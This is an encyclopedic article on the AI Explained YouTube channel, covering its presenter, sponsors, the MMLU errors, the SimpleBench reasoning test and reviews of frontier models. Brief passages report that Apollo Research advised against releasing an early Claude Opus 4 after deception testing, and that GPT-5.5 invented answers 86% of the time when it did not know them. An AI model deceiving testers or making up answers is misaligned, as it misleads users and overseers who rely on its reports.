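# AI Explained: a YouTube channel on frontier AI models, benchmarks and safety

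## The channel, its presenter and its audience

AI Explained is a YouTube channel about artificial intelligence, mainly the newest models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its presenter is a British man who goes by his first name, Philip. He writes for the online magazine Big Think as "Philip L", and his author page there, *Philip L*, lists three articles. They cover AI in the rivalry between China and the United States, the blind spots of generative AI, and when people will believe in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly human ability across most mental work. The page doesn't give his full surname or any earlier career.

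Four terms come up in nearly every video. A large language model, or LLM, is an AI system that learns to predict text and can then answer questions and carry out tasks. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Researchers compare models on a benchmark, a fixed set of scored tasks. When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on the model's abilities, its risks and the company's safety tests.

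Philip became better known in 2023. He writes on the home page of *Simple Bench*, his reasoning test, that in August of that year he was the first to expose numerous errors in MMLU, then a standard exam for language models. He adds that Andrej Karpathy, a researcher known for his work at OpenAI and Tesla, was among those who celebrated the finding.

Philip narrates the videos, and each usually works through the documents behind one release, paper or news story. The 2025 episodes listed in the podcast edition run from about eleven and a half minutes to just under twenty-eight. New videos appear every week or two, more often when several companies release models at once. For example, the April 2026 video on Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company had at first kept from general release, lasts 28 minutes and has eleven chapters. Philip's notes in *AI Explained Official Podcast* link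 to the 244-page system card, Anthropic's technical account of the security flaws the model had found, a New Yorker article and several posts by people in the industry. He writes that he chose his thirty-odd highlights by reading the whole system card himself, without an AI summary. Outsiders can't verify this, but viewers can check his claims against the linked sources, which matters a good deal because he offers no credentials.

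The channel's tone is lighter than the material it covers. The December transcript *Phi-2, Imagen-2, Optimus-Gen-2* (2023) opens with a remark that viewers might have expected "more focus on mistletoe and merriment than models and the MMLU", then goes straight to a small language model from Microsoft.

### Newsletter, podcast, community and app

Philip has built four other outlets around the channel. The newsletter, Signal to Noise, started in 2024 and is free, with paid options. Its archive shows twelve posts between June 2024 and February 2026, nearly all credited only to the channel. In the November 2025 issue, Philip sorted his news under "What Happened?" and "So What?", then rated how far it changed everything with a die face, giving a new Chinese model a four.

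The podcast edition, also from 2024, releases the videos as audio under the same titles. By mid-2026 it had 61 episodes. In the show's description, AI Explained promises coverage of "the arrival of smarter-than-human AI" and calls the podcast "Hype-free".

AI Insiders is a paid community on Patreon, a site where audiences pay creators directly. Members get videos, explainers and documentaries that do not appear on YouTube, along with a members' chat server. According to Philip's author page on Big Think, the community has more than 1,000 members who work in generative AI, across 30 industries. Author pages usually reprint what the author supplies, so the count is probably his own. He offered a discounted tier at $7 a month in November 2025, and his episode notes from early 2026 advertise the community at $9.

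LM Council, the newest of the four, is an app for putting the same question to several models in one group chat. Philip announced it in November 2025 in Signal to Noise's *Kimi K2-Thinking Simple Bench + AI Explained app*, and described himself as its only developer, with AI helping to write the code. Users can have the models vote on an answer, or have one model reflect on what the others wrote, an idea he had tried in 2023 in a project named SmartGPT. The app also has a page of benchmark results, most of them from Epoch AI, a research group that gathers data on AI trends, and the company Scale AI. The SimpleBench scores come from Philip's own testing. Basic use is free, and there are paid tiers.

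### Income and sponsors

The channel's visible income comes from Patreon subscriptions, the paid tiers of the app and sponsors. The amounts are not public. A thousand members at $7 to $9 would bring in $7,000 to $9,000 a month before fees, but the member count and price are both rough, and the estimate assumes that every member pays the advertised price.

The sponsors are easier to trace, because Philip links to them in his episode notes. Some sell tools: AssemblyAI turns speech into text, Storyblocks supplies stock footage, and Weights & Biases makes software for tracking machine-learning experiments. In Audible's notes for *OpenAI Backtracks on Superintelligence + Altman Brings His Timeline Forward*, from January 2025, the Weights & Biases link led to a page about SimpleBench. Other links lead to organisations with a direct interest in AI safety or in testing models, including Epoch AI.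 Gray Swan, whose link appears on Audible with a September 2025 episode, tests AI systems by attacking them. 80,000 Hours gives career advice to people who want to work on the world's most pressing problems, and AI risk is prominent among them. MATS trains new researchers in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

It is not always clear how formal each arrangement was. In 2025 Philip explicitly thanked Storyblocks for sponsoring a video, and Summify's machine-written summary *80,000 Hours* describes that organisation as a sponsor of a January 2026 video. For most of the others, the notes include a web address made for the channel. Advertisers commonly use such addresses to count the visitors a creator sends them, so the addresses suggest a paid arrangement but do not prove one. The eight episodes from January to early April 2026 give an idea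 of the mix.

| Date in 2026 | Main subject | Minutes | Organisation promoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 January | Claude Cowork, Anthropic's tool for office work | 18 | MATS |
| 28 January | An essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei | 22 | 80,000 Hours |
| 6 February | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex | 20 | AssemblyAI |
| 20 February | Gemini 3.1 Pro and the trouble with benchmarks | 19 | Epoch AI |
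| 27 February | The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic | 14 | None |
| 6 March | GPT-5.4 and the same dispute | 22 | None |
| 26 March | A coming OpenAI model and a new reasoning benchmark | 16 | AssemblyAI |
| 8 April | Claude Mythos | 28 | 80,000 Hours |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the three companies whose models the videos mostly cover, do not appear in the last column. That removes the most obvious concern, that they might be paying for good reviews. However, companies sometimes give Philip early access to a model, and he has a reason to want that to continue.

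The safety organisations raise a subtler worry. 80,000 Hours and MATS both want capable people to move into work on AI risk, and they will find more of them among viewers who think the risk is serious and close. A presenter who counts on their money might unintentionally give an alarming result more time than it deserves, or criticise weak safety research too mildly. Philip has closer ties to Epoch AI. He relies on its data for his app, and Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* reports results for his test. He would therefore have several reasons to soften his criticism if Epoch AI got something badly wrong.

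No public evidence shows that any of this has changed what he says, and the table offers slight evidence that it hasn't. The Epoch AI link accompanied a video with "the Downfall of Benchmarks" in its title, although Epoch AI runs benchmarks. The MATS link accompanied a video asking whether the excitement over an AI tool was justified. The two videos on the Pentagon dispute, one of them about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, had no outside sponsor. Still, eight episodes are a very small sample, and titles and notes reveal little about emphasis. A safety organisation will also naturally pick a channel that already takes safety seriously, so a match between sponsor and message would not by itself show that the sponsor had influenced the message. A proper test would compare how Philip treats similar findings with and without a sponsor who cares about them, and nobody seems to have tried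 it.

In *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, Marcus Abramovitch tried to measure what AI safety channels achieve per dollar. He counts advertising and sponsor income as "a very good thing" because it shows that people want to watch. Most of the channels he looked at rely on donations. A creator who depends on one or two charitable funders also has a conflict of interest, arguably a worse one than a creator with a thousand subscribers and a changing list of sponsors.

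Philip's clearest interest is in his own products. He promotes LM Council in all eight sets of notes, and SimpleBench's *simple bench* also directs readers to it, calling it "the Simple Bench app". The app offers many companies' models side by side, so he gains little if one company wins, but he does gain if people believe that no single model is good enough and that comparing several is worth paying for. That view may well be right, and he held it before he had an app to sell. But Philip calls his work "hype-free journalism", and a newspaper that sold a service for comparing the products it reviewed would have to remind readers of this fairly often.

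### Audience and reputation

The best recent figure for the channel's size is 458,000 subscribers, from Summify's *AI Explained*, a page whose newest listed video dates from 10 November 2026. Choppity's *AI Explained Podcast* gives 550,000, but Choppity sells video-editing software, the page is undated, and it describes its other audience figures, 180,000 followers on Spotify and about 150,000 on Apple Podcasts, as estimates. *youtube channels* (2026), a ranking from April, supports the lower figure. It put the channel at roughly 400,000 subscribers, and growth from there to 458,000 by November is plausible. A true figure of 550,000 would require either much faster growth or a large loss of subscribers that nobody has reported. Subscriber counts are a loose measure of audience, since many subscribers skip any given video. A typical upload draws around 100,000 views.

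It is harder to establish who these people are. The newsletter invites newcomers to "Join readers from OpenAI, Microsoft and DeepMind", and *youtube channels* repeats the claim with the word "reportedly". The claim is probably true, but one subscriber from each company would be enough to make it so. It doesn't show how many people at the labs follow Philip, or whether anyone there has acted on what he publishes.

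Researchers and journalists have written very little about the channel as a whole. The most favorable assessment is in *youtube channels*, which lists AI Explained among eight channels worth subscribing to, calls it the consensus "hype filter" and praises its "meticulous research-backed analysis". This praise deserves some caution because *youtube channels* also states, in a closing list of its gaps, that the forum threads meant to support the rating "could not be retrieved in this run". The wording suggests that software did much of the compiling. The "consensus" is based on other roundups, which may be based on each other.

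A smaller but more direct response came from LessWrong, a forum where much discussion of AI safety takes place. The post *broken benchmark mmlu* called Philip's video on the exam's errors "super interesting" and described the findings as very important. One commenter was less enthusiastic, noting that almost all such datasets contain some wrong labels. Both were reacting to one piece of work rather than judging the channel as a whole.

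*who i follow*, a 2026 guide on the same forum, recommends 38 sources on AI safety, strategy and capabilities. It leaves out AI Explained but includes Epoch AI and the 80,000 Hours podcast, both of which are linked in Philip's notes. The omission is weak evidence, because the guide's author reads for several hours a day and mostly recommends writers and researchers, often the same people whose papers and posts Philip turns into videos. Someone who already reads the system cards has less need for a video about them. Still, the omission suggests that the channel is further from the research than the specialists' own reading, though a good deal closer to it than most AI news on YouTube.

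He promises to be free of hype, but some of his titles are written to win clicks, a criticism his reviewers have not pressed. In the autumn of 2026 his titles included "GPT 6 Astra, so good even OpenAI are worried" and "OpenAI Security: Controlling Models is Now 'Hell'", though the word "Hell" is quoted from somebody else. A year earlier he had also published "How Not to Read a Headline on AI". YouTube rewards titles that win clicks, and a channel with sponsors can hardly ignore that, but someone who sees only the titles will get a more excitable picture of AI than someone who watches for twenty minutes.

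## The MMLU errors and SimpleBench

Philip is now best known for a test that shows where AI models fall short, but when he began working on benchmarks in spring 2023, he argued that the standard tests made GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, look weaker than it was. In the video *GPT 4 is Smarter than You Think* he introduced SmartGPT, a way of prompting GPT-4 that raised its scores without changing the model.

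### SmartGPT and the mistakes in MMLU

SmartGPT worked in three stages. First, GPT-4 answered a question several times, with an instruction to work it out step by step. Philip then gave the drafts back to the model and asked it to look for flaws. Finally, GPT-4 picked the best draft and improved it. The method helps only if a model can recognise a mistake it has just made, and GPT-4 sometimes could, according to Summify's summary of the video.

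Philip had tried the method by hand on a few kinds of problem, such as formal logic and college mathematics. To test it properly, he worked with Josh Stapleton, a machine learning engineer, and by August they had evaluated more than 120,000 answers from GPT models, as Philip reports in the follow-up video, *SmartGPT*. They mainly tested it on MMLU, which has over 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. They dropped the self-criticism and the final choice because running the full method on every question would have cost tens of thousands of dollars, according to Shulex's *SmartGPT* (2024), a written version of the video from a company that makes tools for Amazon sellers. They kept the step-by-step reasoning, and used worked examples and a vote among several answers.

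GPT-4 then scored 88.4%, compared with the 86.4% OpenAI had reported. The video's title gives 89.0%. Either figure was an unofficial record, but the run left out the stages that made SmartGPT distinctive, so it doesn't show that self-criticism works.

The mistakes the two men found in the exam turned out to matter more than the record. The forum post *broken benchmark mmlu* lists three kinds. Some questions were missing context needed to answer them, apparently because of careless copying. Others had no single clear answer among the options, and for some the official answer was wrong. Summify's *SmartGPT*, a machine-written summary of the August video, reports errors in business ethics, chemistry and virology.

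A commenter on the forum post guessed that 1 to 2% of MMLU's labels were wrong. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2025) estimated that 6.49% of the exam's questions contain errors, based on a manual check of 5,700 questions, 100 from each subject. In virology, one of the subjects on Philip's list, the figure was 57%. Philip and Stapleton had come across errors while testing a model, but estimating the error rate requires a sample chosen without regard to the model's answers, like the one Gema and colleagues used. The audit still supports Philip's main point, because companies were advertising leads of a point or two on an exam where perhaps one question in fifteen was faulty.

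Philip's claim that he "first exposed" the errors is harder to settle. The audit first appeared in June 2024, ten months after his video, so he was ahead of the best-known academic work. However, anyone who read the question files could have noticed the same faults, and the commenter who guessed 1 to 2% assumed that researchers at the big labs already knew. "First to publicise them widely" would be a safer description. The only evidence of Andrej Karpathy's praise seems to be Philip's own statement, which is plausible because the finding was striking and Karpathy comments on such things in public.

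### How SimpleBench works

At the end of the MMLU work, Philip called for a professional benchmarking organisation, independent of the labs, that would vet every question until it was unambiguous. Nobody set one up in response, and in 2024 he built a much smaller test, SimpleBench. James David Clarke, who shared a copy of its public questions, credits it to "Philip and Hemang". The updated website and technical report came out on 31 October 2024, the day OpenAI added web search to ChatGPT, and Philip covered both in *ChatGPT with Search, Altman AMA*.

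SimpleBench has 213 multiple-choice questions with six options each, so random guessing would score 16.7%. On the site's home page, Philip describes the questions as fully private and vetted by people with PhDs in several fields. Privacy matters because published questions and their answers may end up in a model's training data. Ten of the questions are public, however, so people can see what the test is like.

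Some questions are about space and time, for example where objects end up after somebody moves them. Others test social sense, and the rest are trick questions, which the site formally calls "linguistic adversarial robustness".

*A NotSo Simple Way to Beat Simple Bench* (Sane and McLean, 2024) includes two of the public questions in full. In the first, Agatha stacks five ham sandwiches in Room A, tapes the top of the uppermost one to her walking stick, and walks to Room B. The question asks how many whole sandwiches are in each room. The tape holds only the top slice of bread, and the sandwiches have no sauce to make anything stick to it, so only that slice goes with her. That leaves four whole sandwiches in Room A and none in Room B. The second question asks whether Paul, the only person around, will give CPR to his friend Peter, with whom he once fell out over a Pokémon collection. The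 question describes the quarrel in detail, but the answer is that Paul will definitely help, because nobody would let a friend die over an old quarrel.

The sandwich question, as Sane and McLean print it, also has two identical options among its six. Both are wrong, so the duplication doesn't affect the result, but Philip had complained about this sort of mistake in MMLU.

In another of Philip's questions, somebody puts vegetables on a plate, turns it upside down, and then counts the vegetables still balanced on top. The answer is none, because they fell off when the plate turned over. A reader has to picture the plate to see this, but the question is worded like a primary-school arithmetic problem, and models in 2024 often answered it by doing the arithmetic.

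In an essay that year for the online magazine Freethink, Philip wrote that such failures happen because models "model language, not reality". On this view, a model learns which words tend to follow which. Although this usually works because people mostly write sensible things about the world, it fails when a question sounds like a familiar problem but describes a different situation.

According to Epoch AI, the standard prompt describes the model as an expert at reasoning who will "always pick the most realistic answer", and asks it to think step by step and finish with one letter from A to F. OpenAI's o-series models, which reason at length without prompting, get a version without the request to think step by step. Each model answers the whole set five times, usually at a setting that allows some randomness, and the published score is the average.

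### Scores from 2024 to 2026

Early models scored far below the human average of 83.7%. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 17.8%, barely better than guessing, and the smaller GPT-4o mini scored 10.7%, well below the level of guessing. The table shows how the leading score changed after that, listing each model under the month of its release. Figures up to November 2025 come from that month's SimpleBench leaderboard.

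| Release | Model | Company | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 27.5% |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | OpenAI | 41.7% |
| June 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 62.4% |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 76.4% |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 79.6% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 81.9% |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 86.6% |

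The newsletter writer Mikhail Doroshenko recorded that Claude Fable 5 overtook Gemini 3.1 Pro on SimpleBench by 2.3 points in June 2026. It was still just under the human average. By 21 November 2026, the SimpleBench team had crossed out "Still Surpasses" in the site's heading, "Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models". They had also crossed out a later statement that people outperformed every model tested, including Claude Fable. The team doesn't name the model that prompted the change in the site's introduction.

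A likely answer comes from *SimpleBench* (2026), a page by Tabbit, a company that sells a web browser. It reproduces the leaderboard as of 8 September 2026, with Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6%, GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5% and GPT-6 Astra at 83.6%, 0.1 points below the human average. Tabbit warns that it could not recheck these figures against the source, but they are consistent with the strike-outs and with Claude Fable 5.1's release date, which Willison (2026) gives as 1 September in *Claude Fable 5.1 made me a really nice animated pelican*. The top two models are only 0.1 points apart, so a single snapshot can't show which passed the human average first.

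Some tables of benchmark results give lower scores than others for the same models. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, appears at 71.7% instead of 76.4%. The lower scores are almost certainly corrected for guessing, by subtracting the 16.7% that a guesser would get and dividing by the remaining 83.3%, which gives (76.4 − 16.7) / 83.3 = 71.7%. The same correction lowers the human average to about 80%, so comparing corrected model scores with the uncorrected human average would make the models look several points worse than they are.

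### Do models model only language?

The best SimpleBench score rose from 27.5% to 86.6% in a little over two years, and the later models still learned mostly from text, although they had much more additional training. Philip's phrase was therefore wrong if it meant that a system trained mainly on text could never get such questions right.

It is easier to defend the more modest claim that the models of 2024 relied on familiar wording, which misled them. GPT-4o mini's score is the clearest evidence. Random guessing would score about 16.7%. To score 10.7% over five runs, the model had to be drawn towards particular wrong answers, as one would expect if it was treating the questions as routine arithmetic.

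Malek, Ge and colleagues tested this idea more directly in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025). They took 97 well-known puzzles and edited each one as lightly as possible to make it trivial. In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The chameleons can never all become the same colour, but proving this takes some thought. If there are 15 purple ones instead of 13, they easily can, because each purple one can meet a yellow one and both turn maroon. Models that did well on the hard originals did badly on the easy versions, often because they repeated steps from the famous solution. Malek and colleagues then kept the logic of the easy versions but changed the story, so that the chameleons became football fans, and every model improved. The models could evidently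 do the reasoning, but their memory of the original wording interfered with it.

So "not reality" was probably too strong even for models of that period. Tang (2026) reached a similar view in *BrainBench*, using 100 questions of his own. One asks whether to walk or sail to a repair dock 100 metres along the shore when the boat needs repairing. Tang argues that a model which answers "walk" knows that the boat has to be at the dock but fails to use that knowledge, because walking is the usual answer for a short distance.

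It is less clear what changed between 2024 and 2026. Model size and better general training seem to have mattered more than reasoning at length before answering, although o1-preview's jump in 2024 pointed to reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 44.9% without extended thinking and 46.4% with it. Among reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 scored 53.1%, while the smaller o3-mini scored 22.8%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not a reasoning model, rose from 27.5% to 41.4% between its June and October 2024 versions, a result Philip covered in *The New Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. Tang similarly found in March 2026 that extended thinking added only about three points and lowered scores on some kinds of question.

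The companies may also have trained their models on questions of this type. SimpleBench's format has been public since 2024, and Philip can't test a company's model without sending it the questions, so the companies under test can see the private questions, though not the answer key. There is no evidence that any of them has misused this access. But training on hundreds of similar riddles would improve a model's SimpleBench score without necessarily making it better at picturing the situations they describe.

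### The human baseline

The 83.7% comes from nine people. According to Tabbit's account of the technical report, they were native English speakers with at least high-school mathematics, and each answered 25 randomly chosen questions. That makes 225 answers, or roughly one per question. The site fairly warns that the sample is small, but its main claim depended on the figure for two years.

For a score near 82% on 213 questions, the standard error (the usual size of the error due to chance) is the square root of 0.82 × 0.18 / 213, or about 2.6 points. Averaging five runs reduces the error from a model's own randomness, but not the error from which 213 questions Philip happened to write. The same formula gives an error of about 2.5 points for the human score, but the true error is somewhat larger because the nine participants differ from one another and a single weak or strong one moves the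 average.

In June 2026, Claude Fable 5's 81.9% and the human 83.7% were indistinguishable, so the site had no good grounds for saying that people still outperformed every model. Fable 5.1's lead of 2.9 points is also smaller than the combined error of about 3.4, so the data don't show that it beats the average person, only that the site could no longer claim people were ahead.

Philip also gives a higher human score on the SimpleBench home page, where he writes that English-speaking people, even "smart highschoolers", can score over 90%, while the best models get less than 50%. This figure seems to come from earlier, smaller groups, before the nine took the test. Two models in the September snapshot had reached 83.7%, but none had reached 90%, so whether any had matched a careful person depends on which figure is the better estimate. Philip could settle the matter fairly cheaply by giving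 the whole test to a hundred people, and it is a pity he didn't do so before models reached the human baseline.

The site's text has often lagged behind its data. In November 2025 the introduction still described people as outperforming "all 13 tested LLMs", with o1-preview as the example. The leaderboard below it listed 51 models, with o1-preview in sixteenth place. Philip told readers in Signal to Noise's *Kimi K2 Thinking means business, as does LM Council* that new scores go first to the LM Council app.

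### Reasoning, or being on guard

Even with a perfect baseline, it would be unclear what the test measures. A person who answers 25 of these questions in a row will probably notice by the third or fourth that they are unusual, and read the rest with suspicion. A model normally gets each question separately, and its only warning is the phrase about the "most realistic answer". Part of the gap between people and models in 2024 may therefore have arisen because the people had worked out what sort of test they were taking.

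Sane and McLean's paper of December 2024 offers some evidence for this. They had GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus build up an answer one step at a time, check each step for errors, compare whole chains of reasoning, and start again if an assumption looked doubtful. The method resembles SmartGPT but is more elaborate. With it, the two older models scored about as well as their successors, o1-preview and Claude 3.5. The prompts told the models to consider real-world factors and look for unstated assumptions, which nearly tells them there is a catch. Williams and Huckle (2024) also found that better prompts removed some of the errors in *Easy Problems That LLMs Get Wrong*, a test built on much the same idea.

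But Sane and McLean used only the ten public questions, each worth ten points, and ran each one five times. They warn that 50 trials leave a lot of variation. Philip had tried a specially written prompt on some of the models himself and saw only slight gains, and the conclusion on the site is that "fundamental limitations remain". His result probably deserves more weight than theirs, if he ran it on the full set. A more elaborate method might still do better, though, and in 2023 he had insisted that a benchmark should measure the most a model can do, which is more than one standard prompt shows.

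Tang rejects the word "trick" for questions like these because any adult can answer them without effort. That is true of the boat question and the one about Peter and Paul, but less convincing for Agatha's sandwiches, where plenty of adults would want a second look. People got about one question in six wrong on average, which suggests the same. Philip is more candid than Tang, since he calls a third of his categories trick questions and has never pretended otherwise. The site has also added an open-ended leaderboard beside the multiple-choice one, which should help a little because a list of six options can reveal that "none" is a possible answer.

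Noticing a catch without being warned is arguably part of reasoning. People who ask an AI system for advice don't announce that their question contains an unusual detail, and a system that misses the detail will give bad advice however well it does when warned. SimpleBench can't distinguish a model that missed the catch from one that saw it and still got the physics wrong. Tang sorted his questions into 20 types of trap, with five questions for each, which is better for making that distinction, though he had no formal human baseline.

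### Who uses the scores

Epoch AI includes SimpleBench in its public collection of benchmark results, alongside tests by universities and large companies. This is the strongest sign that the benchmark, made by a YouTube presenter and a collaborator, has influence. It suggests that specialists find the scores useful, but it doesn't confirm that they are accurate. Epoch AI runs some of the tests in the collection itself, but it takes SimpleBench's results directly from Philip's site, so an error in his scoring would also appear in Epoch AI's charts.

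Researchers have used SimpleBench in other ways. Tang drew on the failures it had exposed when he chose his categories, but criticised its three kinds of question as too coarse to show why a model fails. Sane and McLean, who work at the aerospace company Collins, paid for their own experiments on it. Two models have scored above the human average, so SimpleBench is less able to distinguish between the best models. This problem is common, and Philip spent much of a February 2026 video on it.

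## How the channel judges claims about AI's abilities

Philip judges a new model by its SimpleBench score, by reading what the company has published, and by trying the model himself. His video on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released on 22 May 2025, is a good example.

### Claude 4, six hours after release

Philip recorded *Claude 4* within about six hours of the launch. He said he had read the whole 120-page system card in three hours, along with most of a 25-page report on security measures, and had watched the launch video at double speed. He had also tried Opus 4 hundreds of times, because Anthropic had given him early access.

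Anthropic's main claim was about coding, where Opus 4 had a record score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. Philip pointed viewers to a footnote explaining that, to get its highest scores, Anthropic had run the model several times on each problem, discarded attempts that broke existing tests, and used a scoring model to pick the best of the rest. A customer who runs the model only once per problem gets weaker results. Philip advised taking the record with "a slight grain of salt", and added that Google had similarly made Gemini look better by giving it elaborate extra software to finish a Pokémon game.

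His own tests were small. In one, he put a bug into a large program he had been working on, then asked Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to find every bug in it. Both found the planted bug, each found others that the other missed, and each rated the other's fixes above its own. He advised using both models, which is sensible, though a test on one program can't show which is better.

Philip also doubted Anthropic's figure of 99.8% on a test of bias. He wrote a conversation between Emily and Mike, one a soldier and the other a librarian, without revealing which was which. Opus 4 consistently made Emily the librarian, even though one of the answer choices left the matter open. He concluded that 99.8% was "way too generous", while admitting that a single example is easy to criticize. The argument is weak because a model that passes 99.8% of questions still fails some, and he had looked for a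 question it would fail.

He found better material in the system card. On Anthropic's own tests of AI research, Opus 4 did worse than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and all four researchers consulted said it couldn't do a junior researcher's job. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, had advised against releasing an early version. Anthropic made changes but did not have Apollo repeat the tests. A commenter in the forum discussion *anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* also noticed this and called it "a strange choice", but thought companies that admit no risks at all were far worse.

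Philip told viewers not to make too much of ASL-3, the stricter set of safeguards that Anthropic applied to Opus 4, because Anthropic had adopted the safeguards as a precaution before deciding whether the model needed them.

Philip can notice when a company's headline doesn't match its own footnotes by reading this way, but he can't tell what the company left out, and six hours doesn't give him time to ask outside experts. He has kept using this method as the documents have grown longer. In June 2026 he spent all day reading the 319-page card for Claude Fable 5, according to AI Explained's episode notes.

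### What early access buys

Early access mostly gives Philip more time with a model. He had several days with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release in April 2026, long enough to decide that it would become his "daily driver". But his early access to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4 didn't include an API, which lets a program send a model hundreds of questions. As he said both times, he therefore couldn't run SimpleBench before publishing, and he had to rely on his own impressions and the company's numbers on release day, when interest is highest.

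Companies choose which reviewers get early access and can drop them without giving a reason. A reviewer who loses access publishes days behind his competitors or with much less testing. This creates a risk that reviewers will be kinder, even if no company asks them to be.

However, Philip doesn't seem to be protecting his access in AI Explained's *GPT 5.5 Arrives, DeepSeek V4 Drops, and the Compute War Intensifies* (2026). He reports that GPT-5.5 got the highest score on a test of obscure facts, answering 57% correctly, but that when it didn't know the answer, it made one up 86% of the time, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. He also recalls that OpenAI had urged everyone in February to switch to a harder coding benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which GPT-5.5 trailed Opus 4.7 by about six points.

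### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025 Apple researchers published "The Illusion of Thinking", and a post about it on X drew more than 13 million views. Many people took this to mean that AI models don't reason at all and only memorise patterns. Philip read the 30-page paper and replied in *Apple's 'AI Can't Reason' Claim Seen By 13M+*.

In his account of the experiments, the researchers gave models increasingly large puzzles. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs to another peg, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Others involved swapping coloured checkers and ferrying passengers across a river. Accuracy fell to almost nothing as the puzzles grew. On the hardest puzzles the models wrote less reasoning, and they often failed even when the prompt contained the procedure for solving them. The researchers suggested that models might face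 "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

Philip's main reply was that a language model, unlike a calculator, has some chance of getting each step wrong, so a long solution is more likely to contain a mistake. The arithmetic supports this. A tower of *n* discs needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 255 for eight discs, 1,023 for ten and 4,095 for twelve. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time and never corrects a mistake, it will solve the eight-disc tower about 77% of the time, the ten-disc tower 36% of the time, and the twelve-disc tower less than 2% of the time. A graph of those results would look like a sudden collapse, even though the model is equally accurate on every move.

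Philip added that the paper ignored tool use. When asked to multiply two large numbers without tools, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both made up plausible but wrong answers. When he let Opus 4 run code, it wrote a program without being told to and got the answer right.

He also passed on two objections from other people. One, from a reply with Claude Opus listed as a co-author, was that some of the puzzles were impossible to solve as set. If that is correct, those failures aren't evidence about the models' abilities. The other was that some solutions were longer than the 128,000 tokens (pieces of words) that the tested Claude model could write. At roughly ten tokens per move, a 13-disc solution would fit and a 14-disc one would not, so the limit would not explain failures on towers of 13 discs or fewer.

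Philip overreached in places. He said the models recognised that they would run out of space, but a short answer could just as well be a model giving up. He also said the results would not have surprised any serious AI researcher, though he had just described how they surprised Apple's researchers. Accumulated error doesn't fully answer the paper either, because a careful person with the procedure in front of them would check each move and fix any mistakes.

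His overall judgement has still held up much better than the headlines. By the summer of 2026, AI Explained's notes described AI-made "Mathematical breakthroughs that would be called genius if done by humans". He never disputed the narrower finding that models without tools go wrong in long, exact procedures.

### A record and a "downfall"

Eight months later, the exaggeration came from an AI developer. Google DeepMind's product page for its new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, advertised gains "across a wide range of benchmarks". The model scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of visual pattern puzzles, which was more than double its predecessor's score. It also set a record on SimpleBench. Philip responded with a video about the downfall of benchmarks.

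Two machine-written summaries of *Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Downfall of Benchmarks* give similar reasons for doubting benchmark scores. Learning from raw text now takes only about a fifth of the computing power used to train a model. Most of the rest goes to post-training, in which companies train the model on tasks they have chosen. A high score may therefore mainly reflect which tasks a company chose. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for instance, excelled at competitive coding but trailed Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on a broad measure of professional work.

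The format of a test can also affect a model's score. Philip cited the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell, who had pointed out that accuracy on ARC-AGI-2 can change when the same puzzle is encoded differently. A model may be picking up an accidental pattern in the numbers that stand for colours. He made a similar criticism of SimpleBench, whose answer options can give away the trick in a question. Without the options, the models' scores fell by 15 to 20 points.

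That last figure casts doubt on another of his claims in the video, that there may no longer be any text-based test on which the average person clearly beats the best models. Taking 15 to 20 points off Gemini's 79.6% leaves 60 to 65%. The human average of 83.7% came from people who could see the answer options, so nobody knows how far they would drop without them. If they dropped only a little, the open-ended version of SimpleBench would be such a test.

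Other users shared his doubts about the scores. Zvi wrote in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that the model did very well on tests but that most people who tried it briefly were unimpressed. In April, Philip found another example in a version of GPT-5.4 for clinicians, which beat the newer GPT-5.5 on medical questions. He argued that this shouldn't happen if intelligence lay on a single scale. That goes too far, since a doctor can be better at diagnosis than a cleverer person even if general intelligence is real. But the result does support his advice to test a model on the work one needs done.

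"Downfall" was too strong a word for this. Philip still fills his videos with benchmark scores, and he has argued that AI needs good automatic tests to improve itself.

### AI that improves AI

He made that argument in *AI Improves at Self-improving*, his May 2025 video on AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves computer programs. A person supplies a problem, some starting code and an automatic way to score solutions. A small, fast Gemini model proposes many changes, while a larger one proposes fewer but better ones. The system scores each new program, stores the best and builds on them in the next round. It also evolves the prompts it gives the models.

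On a set of several dozen problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, which was about fifty years old. It also recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity through better scheduling and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

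The last result is a small case of recursive self-improvement, since a Gemini model helped cut the next Gemini's training time. Philip called AlphaEvolve "the final proof" that language models are not a dead end, but he didn't think it meant that runaway self-improvement was imminent. The system works only where a computer can score the answer, and much of science needs physical experiments. AlphaEvolve also couldn't have invented itself. The size of the gain supports his caution. At 1% a round, halving the training time would take 69 rounds, even if the savings never got harder to find.

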